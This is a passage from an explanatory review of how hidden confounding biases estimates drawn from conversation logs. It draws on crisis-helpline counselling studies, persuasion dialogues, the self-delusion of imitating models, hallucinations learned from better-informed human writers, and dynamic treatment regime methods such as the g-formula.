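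## How large is the bias in real conversations?

The invented sales log and the game of Pong show that hidden information can make a worse move look better, but not how often this happens in practice. To measure the bias, researchers need to estimate the same effect twice, once from a conversation log and once from an experiment that chose the moves at random. Such pairs of estimates are very rare, and none of the studies below supplies one for human speakers. The nearest substitute comes from a crisis helpline that assigned people to counsellors almost at random.

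### Crisis Text Line

*Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies* (Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2020) studied Crisis Text Line, a free service on which volunteer counsellors exchange text messages with people in distress, known as texters. The paper's main study uses the first 80 conversations of each of the 4,861 counsellors who had held at least 80, or about 389,000 conversations in all. Counsellors complete 30 hours of training before they start, according to *Balancing Objectives in Counseling Conversations* (Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2020).

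The service has two measures of success. After a conversation, it asks texters whether the conversation helped. Only 29 percent of conversations received a rating, and 87 percent of those ratings were positive. The second measure is whether the conversation closed properly, at a moment that suited both people, which happened in 72 percent of conversations. In the rest, the texter stopped replying, sometimes for a reason as trivial as a flat battery.

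Zhang and colleagues asked whether the service could improve outcomes by giving more conversations to counsellors with certain habits, such as writing long replies. They define the allocation effect as the expected difference in outcome between two types of counsellor.

### Two ways that texters distort the comparison

Counsellors choose their own shifts, and the people who write in differ by time of day. Suicidal thoughts came up in 28 percent of conversations at the morning peak and 22 percent in the afternoon. Between midnight and 6 a.m., 75 percent of conversations closed properly, compared with 68 percent between noon and 6 p.m. A counsellor who works nights will therefore look better at closing conversations than an equally skilled colleague who works afternoons.

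This is the bias from assignment. Suppose counsellors J and K have habits τ_J and τ_K, and write A = J for conversations that went to J. The difference between their average outcomes has two parts:

E[Y | τ_J, A = J] − E[Y | τ_K, A = K] = (E[Y | τ_J, A = J] − E[Y | τ_K, A = J]) + (E[Y | τ_K, A = J] − E[Y | τ_K, A = K]).

The first part is the allocation effect among J's texters, which is how they fared minus how they would have fared with a counsellor like K. The second part holds the counsellor's habits fixed and changes only the texters, so it is zero if J and K met the same mix of texters.

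The service assigned texters to counsellors at random within a shift, so Zhang and colleagues compared two counsellors only on shifts that both had worked. They counted the same six-hour block on the same weekday within a three-month period as one shift.

The second bias comes from the interaction itself, so random assignment doesn't remove it. Counsellors say "you're welcome" after texters thank them, so the phrase will correlate with good outcomes without causing them. Other phrases also depend on what came before. In the companion study, Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil found that counsellors' messages containing "sounds frustrating" mostly followed a narrow range of complaints, such as being ignored or judged. A counsellor's average tone therefore depends partly on who happened to write in.

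To address this problem, the researchers measured each counsellor's habits in the even-numbered conversations and outcomes in the odd-numbered ones. If a counsellor happens to get several cheerful texters in the even-numbered conversations, they will make the counsellor's language look more positive, but they can't improve the ratings, which come from texters in the odd-numbered conversations. A lasting habit will be present in both halves. The split can't replace the comparison within shifts, because a counsellor who always works nights meets night-time texters in both halves.

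### What survived the corrections

The habits were conversation length, reply length, reply speed, positive tone, similarity to the texter's previous message, and linguistic coordination (the tendency to pick up the other person's function words). Earlier research had linked all six to outcomes in mental health settings.

When Zhang and colleagues compared single conversations, every behaviour they could measure within one conversation showed a statistically significant difference between good and bad outcomes. Some of these differences mean very little. For example, conversations that closed properly averaged 28.4 messages and the others averaged 20.0, but a conversation that the texter abandons is bound to be shorter.

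They then ranked counsellors by habit and by outcome and measured the agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. When habits and outcomes came from the same conversations, counsellors who had longer conversations appeared much better at closing them. Most of this relationship disappeared when the researchers split the conversations. When they also compared within shifts, the remaining relationship was not statistically significant.

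Conversations in which counsellors used more positive language had better outcomes, but the researchers conclude that this was largely due to the circumstances, perhaps because some texters were easier to help from the start. They don't expect the service to benefit from choosing cheerful counsellors. However, counsellors who tended to write longer messages, or to echo the texter's words more closely, still received better ratings.

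Splitting the data also adds noise, which weakens any correlation, biased or not. A later study of the same service, *Adapting from Downturns* (Nguyen, Olson and colleagues, 2026), helps estimate how much. It used a language model to score how well conversations ended. Each counsellor's average score over 25 even-numbered conversations had a correlation of 0.45 with their average over 25 odd-numbered ones. If outcomes in the earlier study were about as consistent, the standard reliability formula implies that averaging them over 40 conversations instead of 80 would shrink a correlation by about a tenth, which is much too little to explain the change in the correlation for conversation length.

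The habits that survived only weakly predict which counsellors will do well. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on half of the counsellors to predict, from habits in the first 40 conversations, which of two people on the same shift would do better in their next 40. On the other half of the counsellors, it picked the one with better ratings 56.6 percent of the time and the one with more proper closures 50.8 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. These accuracies correspond to Kendall's tau values of about 0.13 and 0.02. Past ratings predicted later ratings less accurately than habits did, at 53.1 percent, while past closures predicted later closures slightly more accurately than habits did, at 51.6 percent.

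### Reassigning counsellors on paper

The researchers simulated a service that used these predictions. For each shift, they assumed that the counsellors with the highest predicted success took every conversation, and they estimated the results from the conversations those counsellors actually held in that shift. When the top quarter took every conversation, ratings improved in 74 percent of the 55 shifts with enough data. The gain was statistically significant at this cut-off and at the others they tried. They found no significant gain in closure across 138 shifts from choosing counsellors by their habits.

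A trial could easily produce worse results than the simulation. If a quarter of the counsellors take all the conversations, each has four times as many on average. The simulation assumes that they are willing to take this many and would perform as well as before. Their skills may also change with experience. Nguyen and colleagues compared the first 50 and latest 50 conversations of counsellors who had held at least 125. Outcomes improved on average, but 36 percent of the counsellors did not improve.

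Assignment within shifts wasn't perfectly random either. The service gives priority to people who are clearly suicidal, and experienced counsellors can hold several conversations at once, so one difficult texter may affect how a counsellor treats another. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge both problems and present the simulation as a check to run before an experiment, not as a replacement for one.

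### An earlier study without the corrections

Four years earlier, in *Large-scale Analysis of Counseling Conversations*, Althoff, Clark and Leskovec (2016) analysed 80,885 conversations from the same service. They used the 15,555 in which the texter answered a follow-up question about whether they felt better, the same or worse. Of the 113 counsellors with more than 15 such answers in long enough conversations, they compared the 40 with the highest success rates and the 40 with the lowest.

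The successful group wrote longer replies to texters' first descriptions of their problems, averaging 15.8 words and punctuation marks, compared with 11.8 for the other group. They also checked their understanding three times as often and moved more quickly from hearing about the problem to working on solutions. Althoff and colleagues call these strategies "actionable" and suggest using them in training, although they describe their results as correlations.

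The researchers considered whether the successful counsellors had easier cases. At that time counsellors picked conversations from a queue, and successful and less successful counsellors both took the first one in line about 60 percent of the time. The two groups also worked similar shifts and handled a similar mix of problems. These checks make a large bias from assignment less likely, but they cover only what the service recorded. The first descriptions that successful counsellors received were slightly longer, which the researchers took as a sign that assignment wasn't quite random.

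The checks don't remove the bias from interaction, because the study sorted counsellors by outcome and then examined their behaviour in the same conversations. Luck adds to the problem. A counsellor with 16 answers and a true success rate of 60 percent will typically score about 12 percentage points too high or too low, but the weakest member of the top group scored less than 8 points above the strongest member of the bottom group. Some counsellors probably reached the top group because they met people who were easier to help, and their language would reflect those people.

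Longer replies went with better outcomes in both studies, but the results for echoing differed. In the 2016 study, the similarity between a counsellor's reply and the texter's first long message averaged 11.9 percent in successful conversations and 14.8 percent in unsuccessful ones. In the 2020 study, more similarity went with better ratings. Confounding may explain the difference, but so may the methods. The 2016 figure covers one reply near the start of a conversation, while the 2020 figure averages over all replies, and the two surveys asked texters different questions.

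### Choosing a counsellor and choosing a reply

Even a perfect estimate of the allocation effect would not show what a dialogue agent should write next, because it only concerns who should take a conversation. Counsellors who write long messages may also be more eloquent or patient, and a texter assigned to them gets those qualities too, but telling a terse counsellor to write more would not add them. Zhang and colleagues make this point and leave the effect of changing a counsellor's behaviour to later work.

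*What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* formally distinguishes two effects. The effect of assigning someone to condition z instead of z′ is E[Y(z) − Y(z′)]. The effect of sending message a instead of a′ at turn t, after history H_t, is E[Y(H_t, a) − Y(H_t, a′)]. Randomly assigning people to conditions identifies the first effect but not the second. For example, researchers might randomly assign a therapist and an internet troll to the same rude chatbot. The therapist soon calms it down, while the troll trades insults with it. Their conversations end up very different because they are different people, so comparing polite with rude conversations would reintroduce confounding into a randomised study. To estimate the effect of a message directly, researchers would have to randomise individual turns.

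Nguyen and colleagues come closer to assessing individual replies. They trained a model to forecast, after each message, the chance that the texter will leave abruptly. In conversations that ended badly, they looked for the counsellor's reply around which this chance rose most. But the forecast after the reply also uses the texter's next message. If the texter answers "never mind", the predicted chance of leaving rises, whether the reply caused that answer or the texter was about to give up anyway. The method is useful for finding difficult moments, its intended purpose, but it can't show that a different reply would have helped.

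The bias measured in the helpline studies also includes more than the effect of hidden confounders. Counsellors saw only text, so an agent that reads the whole transcript has most of the information that shaped their replies. Much of the bias from interaction arose because the researchers reduced each conversation to a few averages. Some causes lie outside the transcript, such as the number of other conversations a counsellor was handling, which could both shorten replies and leave the texter waiting. Nobody has measured how much of the bias comes from these outside causes. Their share might well be larger on the telephone, where the speakers can hear each other.

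### Persuasion: who had already agreed?

Persuasion researchers have mostly had to rely on adjustments within the log. In *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, Petrova, Sokol and State (2026) used language models to label the strategies in 1,017 online dialogues in which one paid worker asked another to donate to a children's charity. Overall, 53.6 percent of the conversations led to a donation. Of the 104 that contained an appeal to guilt, 32.7 percent did, compared with 56.0 percent of the others.

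Guilt appeals may be followed by fewer donations because guilt puts people off, but also because persuaders turn to it after a refusal. Petrova and colleagues adjusted for how positive and how interested the other person sounded during the conversation. Before adjustment, the odds of a donation were 0.38 times as high with a guilt appeal as without one. After adjustment, in a model that also included one other strategy, they were 0.60 times as high. On the log-odds scale that such models use, the association shrank by nearly half.

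Appeals to commitment and consistency were associated with more donations, but the association was no longer distinguishable from chance once the researchers adjusted for the same two measures (p rose from 0.014 to 0.454). The original association could still reflect a real effect. If an appeal works by making people more interested, adjusting for interest removes part of that effect.

The result for reciprocity, which means offering something in return, held up after adjustment, but the agreement to donate may have prompted the offer. In the paper's example, the persuader seems to be answering someone who has just agreed to give: "That's great! Every bit helps, I will match your donation myself." The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out this reverse causation for reciprocity or commitment.

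### Experiments that randomised something else

Several recent experiments come close to the missing comparison. Tannenbaum's trial of the sales agent Javo randomised which agent each visitor met but did not randomise what the agents said. Javo asked about the customer's needs before making a recommendation in 82 percent of conversations, compared with 61 percent for the general-purpose model it outsold. Tannenbaum says this comparison can't prove that the questions caused the extra sales.

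On a benchmark with simulated customers, a version of Javo trained only to imitate sellers scored 6.51 out of 10, and a version that had also learned from the preferred turns scored 7.13. Only the finished agent talked with real visitors. The benchmark is a poor substitute for real visitors, because when its developers scored models in English with two different simulated customers, the two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.24.

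The experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) has the same limitation. It randomly assigned people to different versions of a chatbot, and one version led them to choose sponsored products 20.5 percentage points more often than a subtler one. Adjusting for eleven persuasive strategies reduced the difference to 8.8 points. But the chatbot adapted its strategies to each person, so the researchers describe their estimates for the strategies as associations.

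*Automated Feedback to Peer Tutors Increases Their Talk Moves and Learner Reasoning* (Demszky, Hicke and colleagues, 2026) reports a tutoring trial with 1,030 volunteers who taught mathematics online to small groups. Tutors were randomly chosen to get automated feedback after sessions. Those who got it asked for learners' ideas more often and built on them more, and their learners voiced more reasoning. The increases were between 8 and 15 percent, although tutors still did about nine-tenths of the talking. The trial shows that feedback changes conversations, but not which change in the tutors' behaviour led learners to voice more reasoning, since the feedback encouraged several at once. An earlier off-policy evaluation used the same recordings but didn't estimate the effects of the trial, so nobody has yet compared the two kinds of result.

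### A log-trained score against 27 experiments

Meta has published the most direct comparison, though its logs come from an AI assistant. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on logged conversations to predict whether a user would start a new session within six hours. Different versions of the assistant then answered 4,832 fixed prompts, and the researchers used the classifier's average score to predict which version people would use more. They checked these predictions against actual use over seven days in randomised experiments, comparing 489 pairs of versions from 27 experiments.

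Some of the predictions were badly wrong. One batch included 22 comparisons between models of different capability levels. The experiments showed a clear difference in all 22, and the score predicted the wrong direction every time. The next batch had 113 comparisons, and the score gave a definite prediction for 72 of them. The predicted direction was right in 24 and wrong in 31, and the experiments showed no clear difference in the other 17.

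All 31 reversals again involved models of different capability levels. For models of the same level, the score made 40 definite predictions, of which 23 were right and none had the wrong sign. The score had done much better in an earlier set of 286 comparisons, with only eight reversals, so a developer who had checked it against those experiments would have had little warning of the later reversals.

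Li and colleagues also tested a formula that combined the score with the models' capability levels and other facts known before launch. They fitted it to earlier experiments and then left it unchanged. In the batch of 113 comparisons, it made 75 definite predictions, of which 58 were right and none had the wrong sign. Fitting such a formula requires past experiments, which a firm with only conversation logs doesn't have.

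These reversals can't be due to human speakers' private knowledge, because a program wrote the logged replies. The score may have failed on stronger models because their answers were unlike those in the log. The six-hour target is another possible cause because, as the researchers note, people may come back soon either because an answer was useful or because it wasn't. In logs of human sellers or tutors, hidden confounding would add further error, which no comparison of this kind has yet measured.

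## What goes wrong when a model imitates speakers who knew more than it does?

A developer might try to avoid biased action values by ignoring outcomes and training a model only to reproduce what people said. Such a model would match the sellers in the invented sales log, but that example involved a single move. In a longer conversation, the model has to continue from its own earlier sentences, and it learned to do this from people who had reasons for what they said.

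*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes the resulting error, self-delusion, in which a model treats its own earlier output as evidence about facts it never observed.

### The prize and the frog

Their example has two closed boxes, one with a prize inside and the other with a frog, and each is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert is told which box has the prize and always opens that one. The record shows which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert was told. Across the record, the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

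A model trained on the record predicts the expert perfectly well. If the expert opens box 1, the prize must be there. Now let the model take the expert's place. It chooses each box as often as the expert did, which amounts to tossing a coin. Suppose it opens box 1. Write θ for the location of the prize and a for the box opened. By Bayes' rule,

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = P(a = 1 | θ = 1) · P(θ = 1) / P(a = 1) = (1 × ½) / ½ = 1.

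The model therefore predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half. It would have made the same prediction after choosing box 2.

The mistake lies in the term P(a = 1 | θ = 1), which describes how the expert chose. The model's choice had nothing to do with θ. Statisticians call a move made in this way an intervention and write it do(a). If the model opens box 1 with probability q wherever the prize is, then

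P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = (q × ½) / (q × ½ + q × ½) = ½.

The chance of finding the prize is then 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½, which is correct. More recordings of the expert wouldn't fix the first calculation, because the model already describes the expert perfectly.

### A support agent that can't see the account

The guidelines in *Action-Based Conversations Dataset* cover a similar situation. A customer complains about a service they say they never ordered. The human agent pulls up the account and checks the system, which returns yes or no. If the customer is right, the agent removes the service, and if not, the agent explains the mistake.

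Suppose a company keeps only the transcripts of calls in which customers say they never signed up for a service, and half the complaints are justified. A model trained on the transcripts will tell half the customers that it has removed the service and the other half that they signed up for it. Either way, it will continue as though someone had checked. For example, after telling a customer that they signed up, it might explain the cancellation fee, because human agents did so at that point.

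The customer's reply should correct the model's error, but self-delusion weakens its effect. Suppose half of complaints are justified, human agents were right 90 percent of the time, and customers protest three times as often when their complaint is justified. The model guesses that a customer signed up, and the customer protests. Only the protest is evidence, and it raises the chance that the complaint is justified from 50 to 75 percent. But a model that treats its own statement like a human agent's starts from odds of 9 to 1 that the customer signed up. The protest reduces these to 3 to 1, so the model puts the chance that the complaint is justified at 25 percent.

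Ortega and colleagues simulated this problem over many rounds of a gambling game with five options. The best option pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The expert knows which is best and picks it 60 percent of the time, and each of the others 10 percent. If a model treats its own choices as the expert's, then each time it picks an option, it multiplies its estimated odds that this option is the best, relative to any other, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. A failure to pay out divides those odds by only 3, so each failed attempt doubles them.

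In one run of 20 rounds, such a model picked the same wrong option 19 times, although that option paid out only five times. In another run it mostly chose a wrong option, and in a third it settled on the right one. A model that treated its choices as interventions settled on the best option in all three of its runs.

### What the remedy requires

The remedy is to treat the model's own output as an intervention and the other person's replies as evidence. A program can sample a guess about the hidden fact from its current probabilities, act as the expert would if the guess were right, and then update those probabilities only on the reply.

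Handling a hidden fact correctly requires knowing whether the conversation established it or only reported it, and a transcript doesn't mark the difference. If an agent grants a discount and the billing system honours it, the price has changed, and the model should continue on that basis. But telling a customer that they signed up in March doesn't change when they signed up.

Ordinary language models have no separate representation of the hidden fact to update, so Ortega and colleagues propose a training method they call counterfactual teaching. At each turn, the model predicts the next move of an expert who knows the hidden fact, then makes its own move. The expert reveals what they would have done, and training makes that answer more probable. The conversation continues from the model's move. Because the model's own moves are unrelated to the hidden fact, it learns not to draw conclusions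 about the fact from them. For the support agent, staff with access to the accounts would correct it throughout live or staged calls.

Old logs can't replace these staff. If the human agent removed the service and the model instead says that the customer signed up, the log doesn't show what would have happened next. A log in which a human agent did say this doesn't show it either, because that customer probably had signed up. Ortega and colleagues leave learning from recordings alone as an open problem, and argue that even a dataset of every possible conversation wouldn't solve it without assumptions about the hidden fact.

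One way to correct a model without the expert is to retrain it on its own attempts. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a simulated padlock that has 15 switches. The correct settings of the first ten never changed, while the other five varied from game to game. A small model learned from games played by experts who knew all 15. It then tended to predict that the padlock would open after its own guesses, as it always had for the experts. After the researchers retrained it on its own games, labelled with whether the padlock had opened, a measure of the gap between the predicted and true chances of success fell from 1.386 to 0.177.

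The retrained model found the right code in only 17.1 percent of games, up from 16.3 percent before. Retraining made its predictions more accurate but couldn't give it the five missing settings. The labels were also essential. Ortega and colleagues warn that retraining a model on its own text, without anything to correct it, would only confirm its delusions.

### The connection with biased estimates

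Self-delusion and observational confounding both arise from a hidden fact that influences the move and the outcome. Ortega and colleagues call the location of the prize a confounder, although they describe the two problems as "unrelated" in a footnote. The covariance formula for biased action values also gives the right gap here. The expert's probability of opening box 1 and the chance of finding a prize there are both 1 if the prize is in box 1 and 0 if it isn't. Their covariance is 0.25, and dividing by the overall probability of opening box 1 gives 0.5, the difference between certainty and an even chance.

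The two errors arise at different points, however. An analyst who estimates the value of opening box 1 gets it wrong before any agent has acted, even if there is only one move to make. An imitator doesn't need to estimate values, and it chooses each first move as often as the expert did. Its error begins when it continues from a history that includes its own move. Recording the hidden fact and giving it to the model would prevent both errors.

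### Asking for a successful call

Another approach is to label each logged conversation with its outcome, train a model to imitate conversations given their labels, and then prompt it to imitate successful ones. This reintroduces hidden confounding, even for a single move.

In the sales log, 400 of the 1,000 calls ended in a sale, and the sellers had pushed in 250 of those. A model asked for a successful call will therefore push 62.5 percent of the time. Of the 400 buyers, 310 had been ready to buy, so the model behaves as if 77.5 percent of customers were ready, when only half are. It would sell to 38.75 percent of customers (0.625 × 0.35 + 0.375 × 0.45), compared with 40 percent for plain imitation.

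Ortega and colleagues explain that choosing the desired outcome is itself an action. In the log, the label "sale" is evidence about the customer because it records what happened, but when a developer enters it before a call, it shows only what the developer wants.

Douglas and colleagues point out that the logged speakers' skill can also be a hidden fact. In their card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows, and every other sequence loses. Among random players who won, two-thirds started with a heart, because most who started with a diamond later made a mistake. A model trained on these games and asked to win will therefore start with a heart two-thirds of the time, even though it would go on to play all three diamonds if it started with one. A sales agent could similarly avoid a careful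 series of questions because the average seller in the log handled the answers badly.

Repeated retraining on the model's own successes corrects this too. Douglas and colleagues prove that it leads to an optimal strategy in the limit, provided that the initial strategy has some chance of making each possible move. They also tested it on noughts and crosses against an opponent who moved at random. When a model asked to win went first, its average score rose from 0.71 to 0.83 after two rounds of retraining, counting a draw as half a win. In the sales example, one round would reduce pushing from 62.5 to about 56 percent. Further rounds would gradually eliminate it, but each round needs new calls with real customers.

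### Does imitation teach a model to make things up?

The support agent invents its first claim about the account, before any self-delusion begins. One explanation for such answers is that the people who wrote the training examples knew the facts, while the model learned only to answer questions confidently. Researchers have tested parts of this idea, mostly outside dialogue.

The newest work, *Look Before You LEAP* (2026), concerns questions about images. A teacher model sees a close-up of the relevant part of a picture, and a student model learns to imitate it from the whole picture. The paper's analysis shows that training the student to match the teacher more closely can't remove the gap between them unless the student's representation of the picture changes. Imitation also suppressed the student's use of tools. A support agent trained on conversations in which the human agents already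 had the account open might similarly learn not to ask for the details it needs.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tested whether models lose facts they once had because they learn to answer whether or not they know the answer. They trained a small language model on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it didn't. Its accuracy on other familiar facts fell by about 15 percentage points from its peak, but stayed stable when the training included only known facts. They then taught it the locations of invented places, some with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others with random codes. With a million new facts, the realistic names reduced accuracy on real places by 39 points. The codes reduced it by at most 4 points, regardless of the number of facts.

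If the model had learned to answer whether or not it had the relevant information, both kinds of name should have caused similar damage. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the new facts interfered with similar old ones. Their result doesn't settle the question for the support agent, because they counted only wrong answers to questions the model had previously answered correctly, and the support agent never had the information in the account.

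Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, trained models to imitate copies of themselves that could see extra material, such as an expert's demonstration. On science questions, one model's average stated confidence rose from 90 to 97 percent, and its accuracy from 31 to 49 percent. The researchers say this kind of training worsens overconfidence, but in this case the gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed from 58.7 to 48.1 points.

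Their results on using software tools are stronger evidence of harm. Before training, the same model gave a correct answer a higher confidence than a wrong one in 40 percent of comparisons. After training, this fell to 8.5 percent, largely because the model was almost always near full confidence. The researchers then changed the training to teach the model to state its own success rate, measured over several attempts. This raised the figure to 55.5 percent without reducing accuracy.

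In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that a model solving math problems used words such as "wait" and "maybe" 8.8 times per answer when it could see the solution, compared with 182.5 times when it couldn't. After they trained the model on 800 correct answers written with the solution in view, its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination fell from 54.8 to 20.2 percent. When they trained it instead on 800 correct answers written without the solution, it scored 51.0 percent. The answers written with the solution in view were also about one-sixth as long, so fewer expressions of doubt may not explain the whole drop.

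*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) used training answers in which the model had suppressed its expressions of doubt. Scores on the same competition fell from 13.3 to 6.7 percent for one model and from 16.7 to 3.3 percent for another. The competition has only 30 problems, so the models got two and four fewer right, respectively.

Methods for reducing the harm often compare a teacher's predictions with the student's. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) describes one that ignores the teacher wherever their predictions differ too much, because the teacher's extra information has probably influenced it there. This comparison is harder with human logs, which record what a person said but not how likely they were to say something else.

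#### Customer service and X-ray reports

Some evidence comes from customer service. In *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue*, Gao, Shen and colleagues (2025) extracted reasoning patterns from the calls of ByteDance's top-rated human agents and used them to produce training examples. Three models trained on these examples gave unsupported or illogical answers more often on a set of difficult cases, with rates rising from 45.3 to 50.3 percent, from 41.4 to 48.4 percent and from 23.7 to 43.9 percent. Later training that penalised such answers reduced the rates to 28.2, 25.1 and 19.7 percent respectively.

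Hidden information may have contributed to the increase, but the study doesn't isolate its effect. In tests of the third model, training on the human replies alone gave a rate of 28.1 percent, far below 43.9 percent, so most of that model's increase probably had another cause. A recruitment agent described in *SimRPD* (2026) failed in a related way. When a user couldn't see a contact card, the agent offered to arrange a phone call, which a human recruiter could have done but its system could not.

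Radiology provides a clearer test because researchers know what the human writers saw. Radiologists compare a chest X-ray with the patient's earlier scans and write phrases such as "new from prior exam". In *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained one version of a model on single images and another with earlier scans and other clinical details, then tested both without the extra material. The version trained on single images used words implying a comparison in 22.9 percent of its descriptions of findings and 43.8 percent of its summaries, compared with 10.7 and 25.8 percent for the other version. The word list included "increased" and "stable", so it probably caught some harmless sentences as well.

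Recording what the writers knew therefore helped even when the model later had to work without that information. A company that stored account details with its call logs could train a support agent the same way, so that the agent learned to talk differently when it had no access to an account.

Developers can also remove the unsupported sentences from the training data. *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023) reports that 43.0 percent of a model's X-ray reports referred to earlier scans it had never seen. Deleting such references from the training data reduced them in the model's reports by 99.8 percent, but a measure of clinical accuracy fell by 4.0 percent. *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* (2024) describes training a model to prefer reports without these references. In an expert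 review of 33 cases, the share of reports mentioning an earlier scan rose from 33 to 45 percent after imitation training, then fell to between 18 and 24 percent after preference training. But in one version, the share with major clinical errors rose from 61 to 85 percent.

### When the transcript reveals the hidden fact

A long, informative conversation can make self-delusion almost harmless. Suppose the customer in the support call answers five questions, and each answer is three times as likely if the complaint is justified. The correct probability that it is justified is then 99.6 percent. A model that still counts its mistaken first sentence as evidence arrives at 96.4 percent, which will rarely lead to a different decision. Ortega and colleagues likewise say that when observations reveal most of the hidden fact, it makes little difference if a language model treats its own words as evidence.

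*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) supports this with a mathematical limit on how much worse an imitator can perform than an expert. The limit is the same whether the expert had no extra information or had extra information that the conversation so far fully reveals.

The revealing details have to come from the customer or from a tool, however. A log may seem informative because the human agent read out an order date, but a model without access to the account would have to make that date up. Even when the customer has supplied a fact, the model may fail to use it. In *Look Before You LEAP*, the teacher's close-up came from the student's own picture, so the student already had every pixel, but it didn't learn where to look by imitating the teacher. Similarly, a customer might mention an order date at the start of a long call. If the human agents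 in the log read such dates from a screen, a model won't learn from their replies to go back and find it.

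## What do methods for dynamic treatment regimes offer?

Medical statisticians have studied confounding in sequences of decisions since the 1980s. A doctor treating a chronic illness chooses a treatment, sees how the patient responds and chooses again, and may learn only much later whether the whole course worked. A dynamic treatment regime is a rule that chooses each treatment from the patient's history so far. Researchers have studied such rules for depression, HIV, cancer and alcohol abuse (Ghosh and Chakraborty, *Comparison of Dynamic Treatment Regimes with An Ordinal Outcome*, 2018).

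*Optimal dynamic treatment regimes* (Murphy, 2003) describes a treatment regime that used home visits instead of drugs. The visits were part of Fast Track, a programme to prevent conduct disorders in children. Every semester a counsellor answered six questions about parenting and family life, and the total score set the number of visits for the next semester. Families with a score of 8 or less, who needed the most help, got 16 visits. Those with 9 to 16 got eight, and the rest got four. The team didn't want to give every family the maximum because too many visits might make families dependent or drive them away.

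A dialogue agent's strategy has the same form as a dynamic treatment regime. The transcript so far corresponds to the patient's history, the next move to the treatment, and a sale or a good rating to recovery. The other person's reply corresponds to a test result, because it is partly an effect of the last move and also guides the next one. Ordinary statistical adjustment handles such variables badly, and the medical methods exist largely to deal with them.

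Medical records also contain decisions that no written rule explains. *Marginal mean models for dynamic regimes* (Murphy, van der Laan and Robins, 2001) distinguishes the "planned selection" that a treatment rule requires from the "unplanned selection" that results when staff use their own judgement. Nearly all selection in logs of human conversation is unplanned.

### Two turns with a client

Suppose a counsellor can open a conversation with an open question or with advice. Clients disclose their main problem with probability 0.6 after the question and 0.3 after advice. The counsellor then either offers a plan or keeps listening. The chance of a good outcome depends on the client's reply and this second move:

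| Client's reply | Offer a plan | Keep listening |
|---|---|---|
| Discloses the problem | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Doesn't disclose it | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Assume for now that counsellors chose their openings at random and based their second moves only on what the client had written. Of 1,000 logged conversations that opened with a question, 600 led to disclosure. Counsellors offered a plan in 80 percent of those and in 20 percent of the other 400. Of the 560 conversations with a plan, 408 (73 percent) had a good outcome, 384 with disclosure and 24 without.

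An agent that always asked the question and always offered a plan would do worse than that, because it would also offer plans to the many clients who hadn't disclosed anything. Disclosure is a confounder here, but the log records it, so an analyst can correct for it.

One correction is the g-formula, which Robins (1986) introduced in *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies*. His application was to the health of workers exposed to a hazard over many years. Workers who fall ill tend to leave, so those with the longest exposure can look misleadingly healthy. For two turns, and leaving out any background recorded before the first move, the formula is

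E[Y(a₁, a₂)] = Σₛ P(s | a₁) · E[Y | a₁, s, a₂],

where s is the client's reply. The analyst finds the success rate of the second move after each reply, then averages these rates according to how often each reply follows the first move. For a question followed by a plan, this gives 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60. To evaluate a strategy that responds to the client, the analyst replaces a₂ with d(s), the move the strategy would make after reply s.

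Inverse-probability weighting reaches the same answer by another route. *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures* sets out the two formulas side by side and notes that they are equivalent. In the notation used for behaviour policies, the second is

E[Y(a₁, a₂)] = E[ 1{A₁ = a₁, A₂ = a₂} · Y / ( b(a₁) · b(a₂ | a₁, S) ) ],

where 1{…} equals 1 for conversations that contain exactly these two moves and 0 for all others. This is the weighting used in off-policy evaluation, applied to a fixed pair of moves. Among the conversations that opened with a question, the 384 successful plans after disclosure each count 1/0.8 = 1.25 times, and the 24 others count 1/0.2 = 5 times. The total is 480 + 120 = 600 successes in 1,000 conversations, or 60 percent again.

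The weights can become very large when a move is rare. *Sensitivity Analysis for Marginal Structural Models* (2022) gives a common refinement, which multiplies each weight by the probability of the moves given the earlier moves but not the replies. Counsellors who opened with a question offered a plan 56 percent of the time, so the weights for the second move become 0.56/0.8 = 0.7 and 0.56/0.2 = 2.8. These weights average 1 across the 560 plans and still give a success rate of 60 percent.

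### Working backwards from the last move

The g-formula evaluates a strategy that someone has already chosen. To find the best one, Murphy uses backward induction, which starts with the last decision:

Q₂(h₂, a₂) = E[Y | H₂ = h₂, A₂ = a₂], V₂(h₂) = max over a₂ of Q₂(h₂, a₂),

Q₁(h₁, a₁) = E[V₂(H₂) | H₁ = h₁, A₁ = a₁].

Here h₂ contains the opening and the client's reply, and V₂ is the value of the best second move. The analyst solves the last turn first, then treats V₂ as the outcome of the previous turn. For conversations with more turns, the analyst repeats the second line. This is the Q-learning method used for bargaining agents, with a fixed number of turns, no discounting and a single reward at the end.

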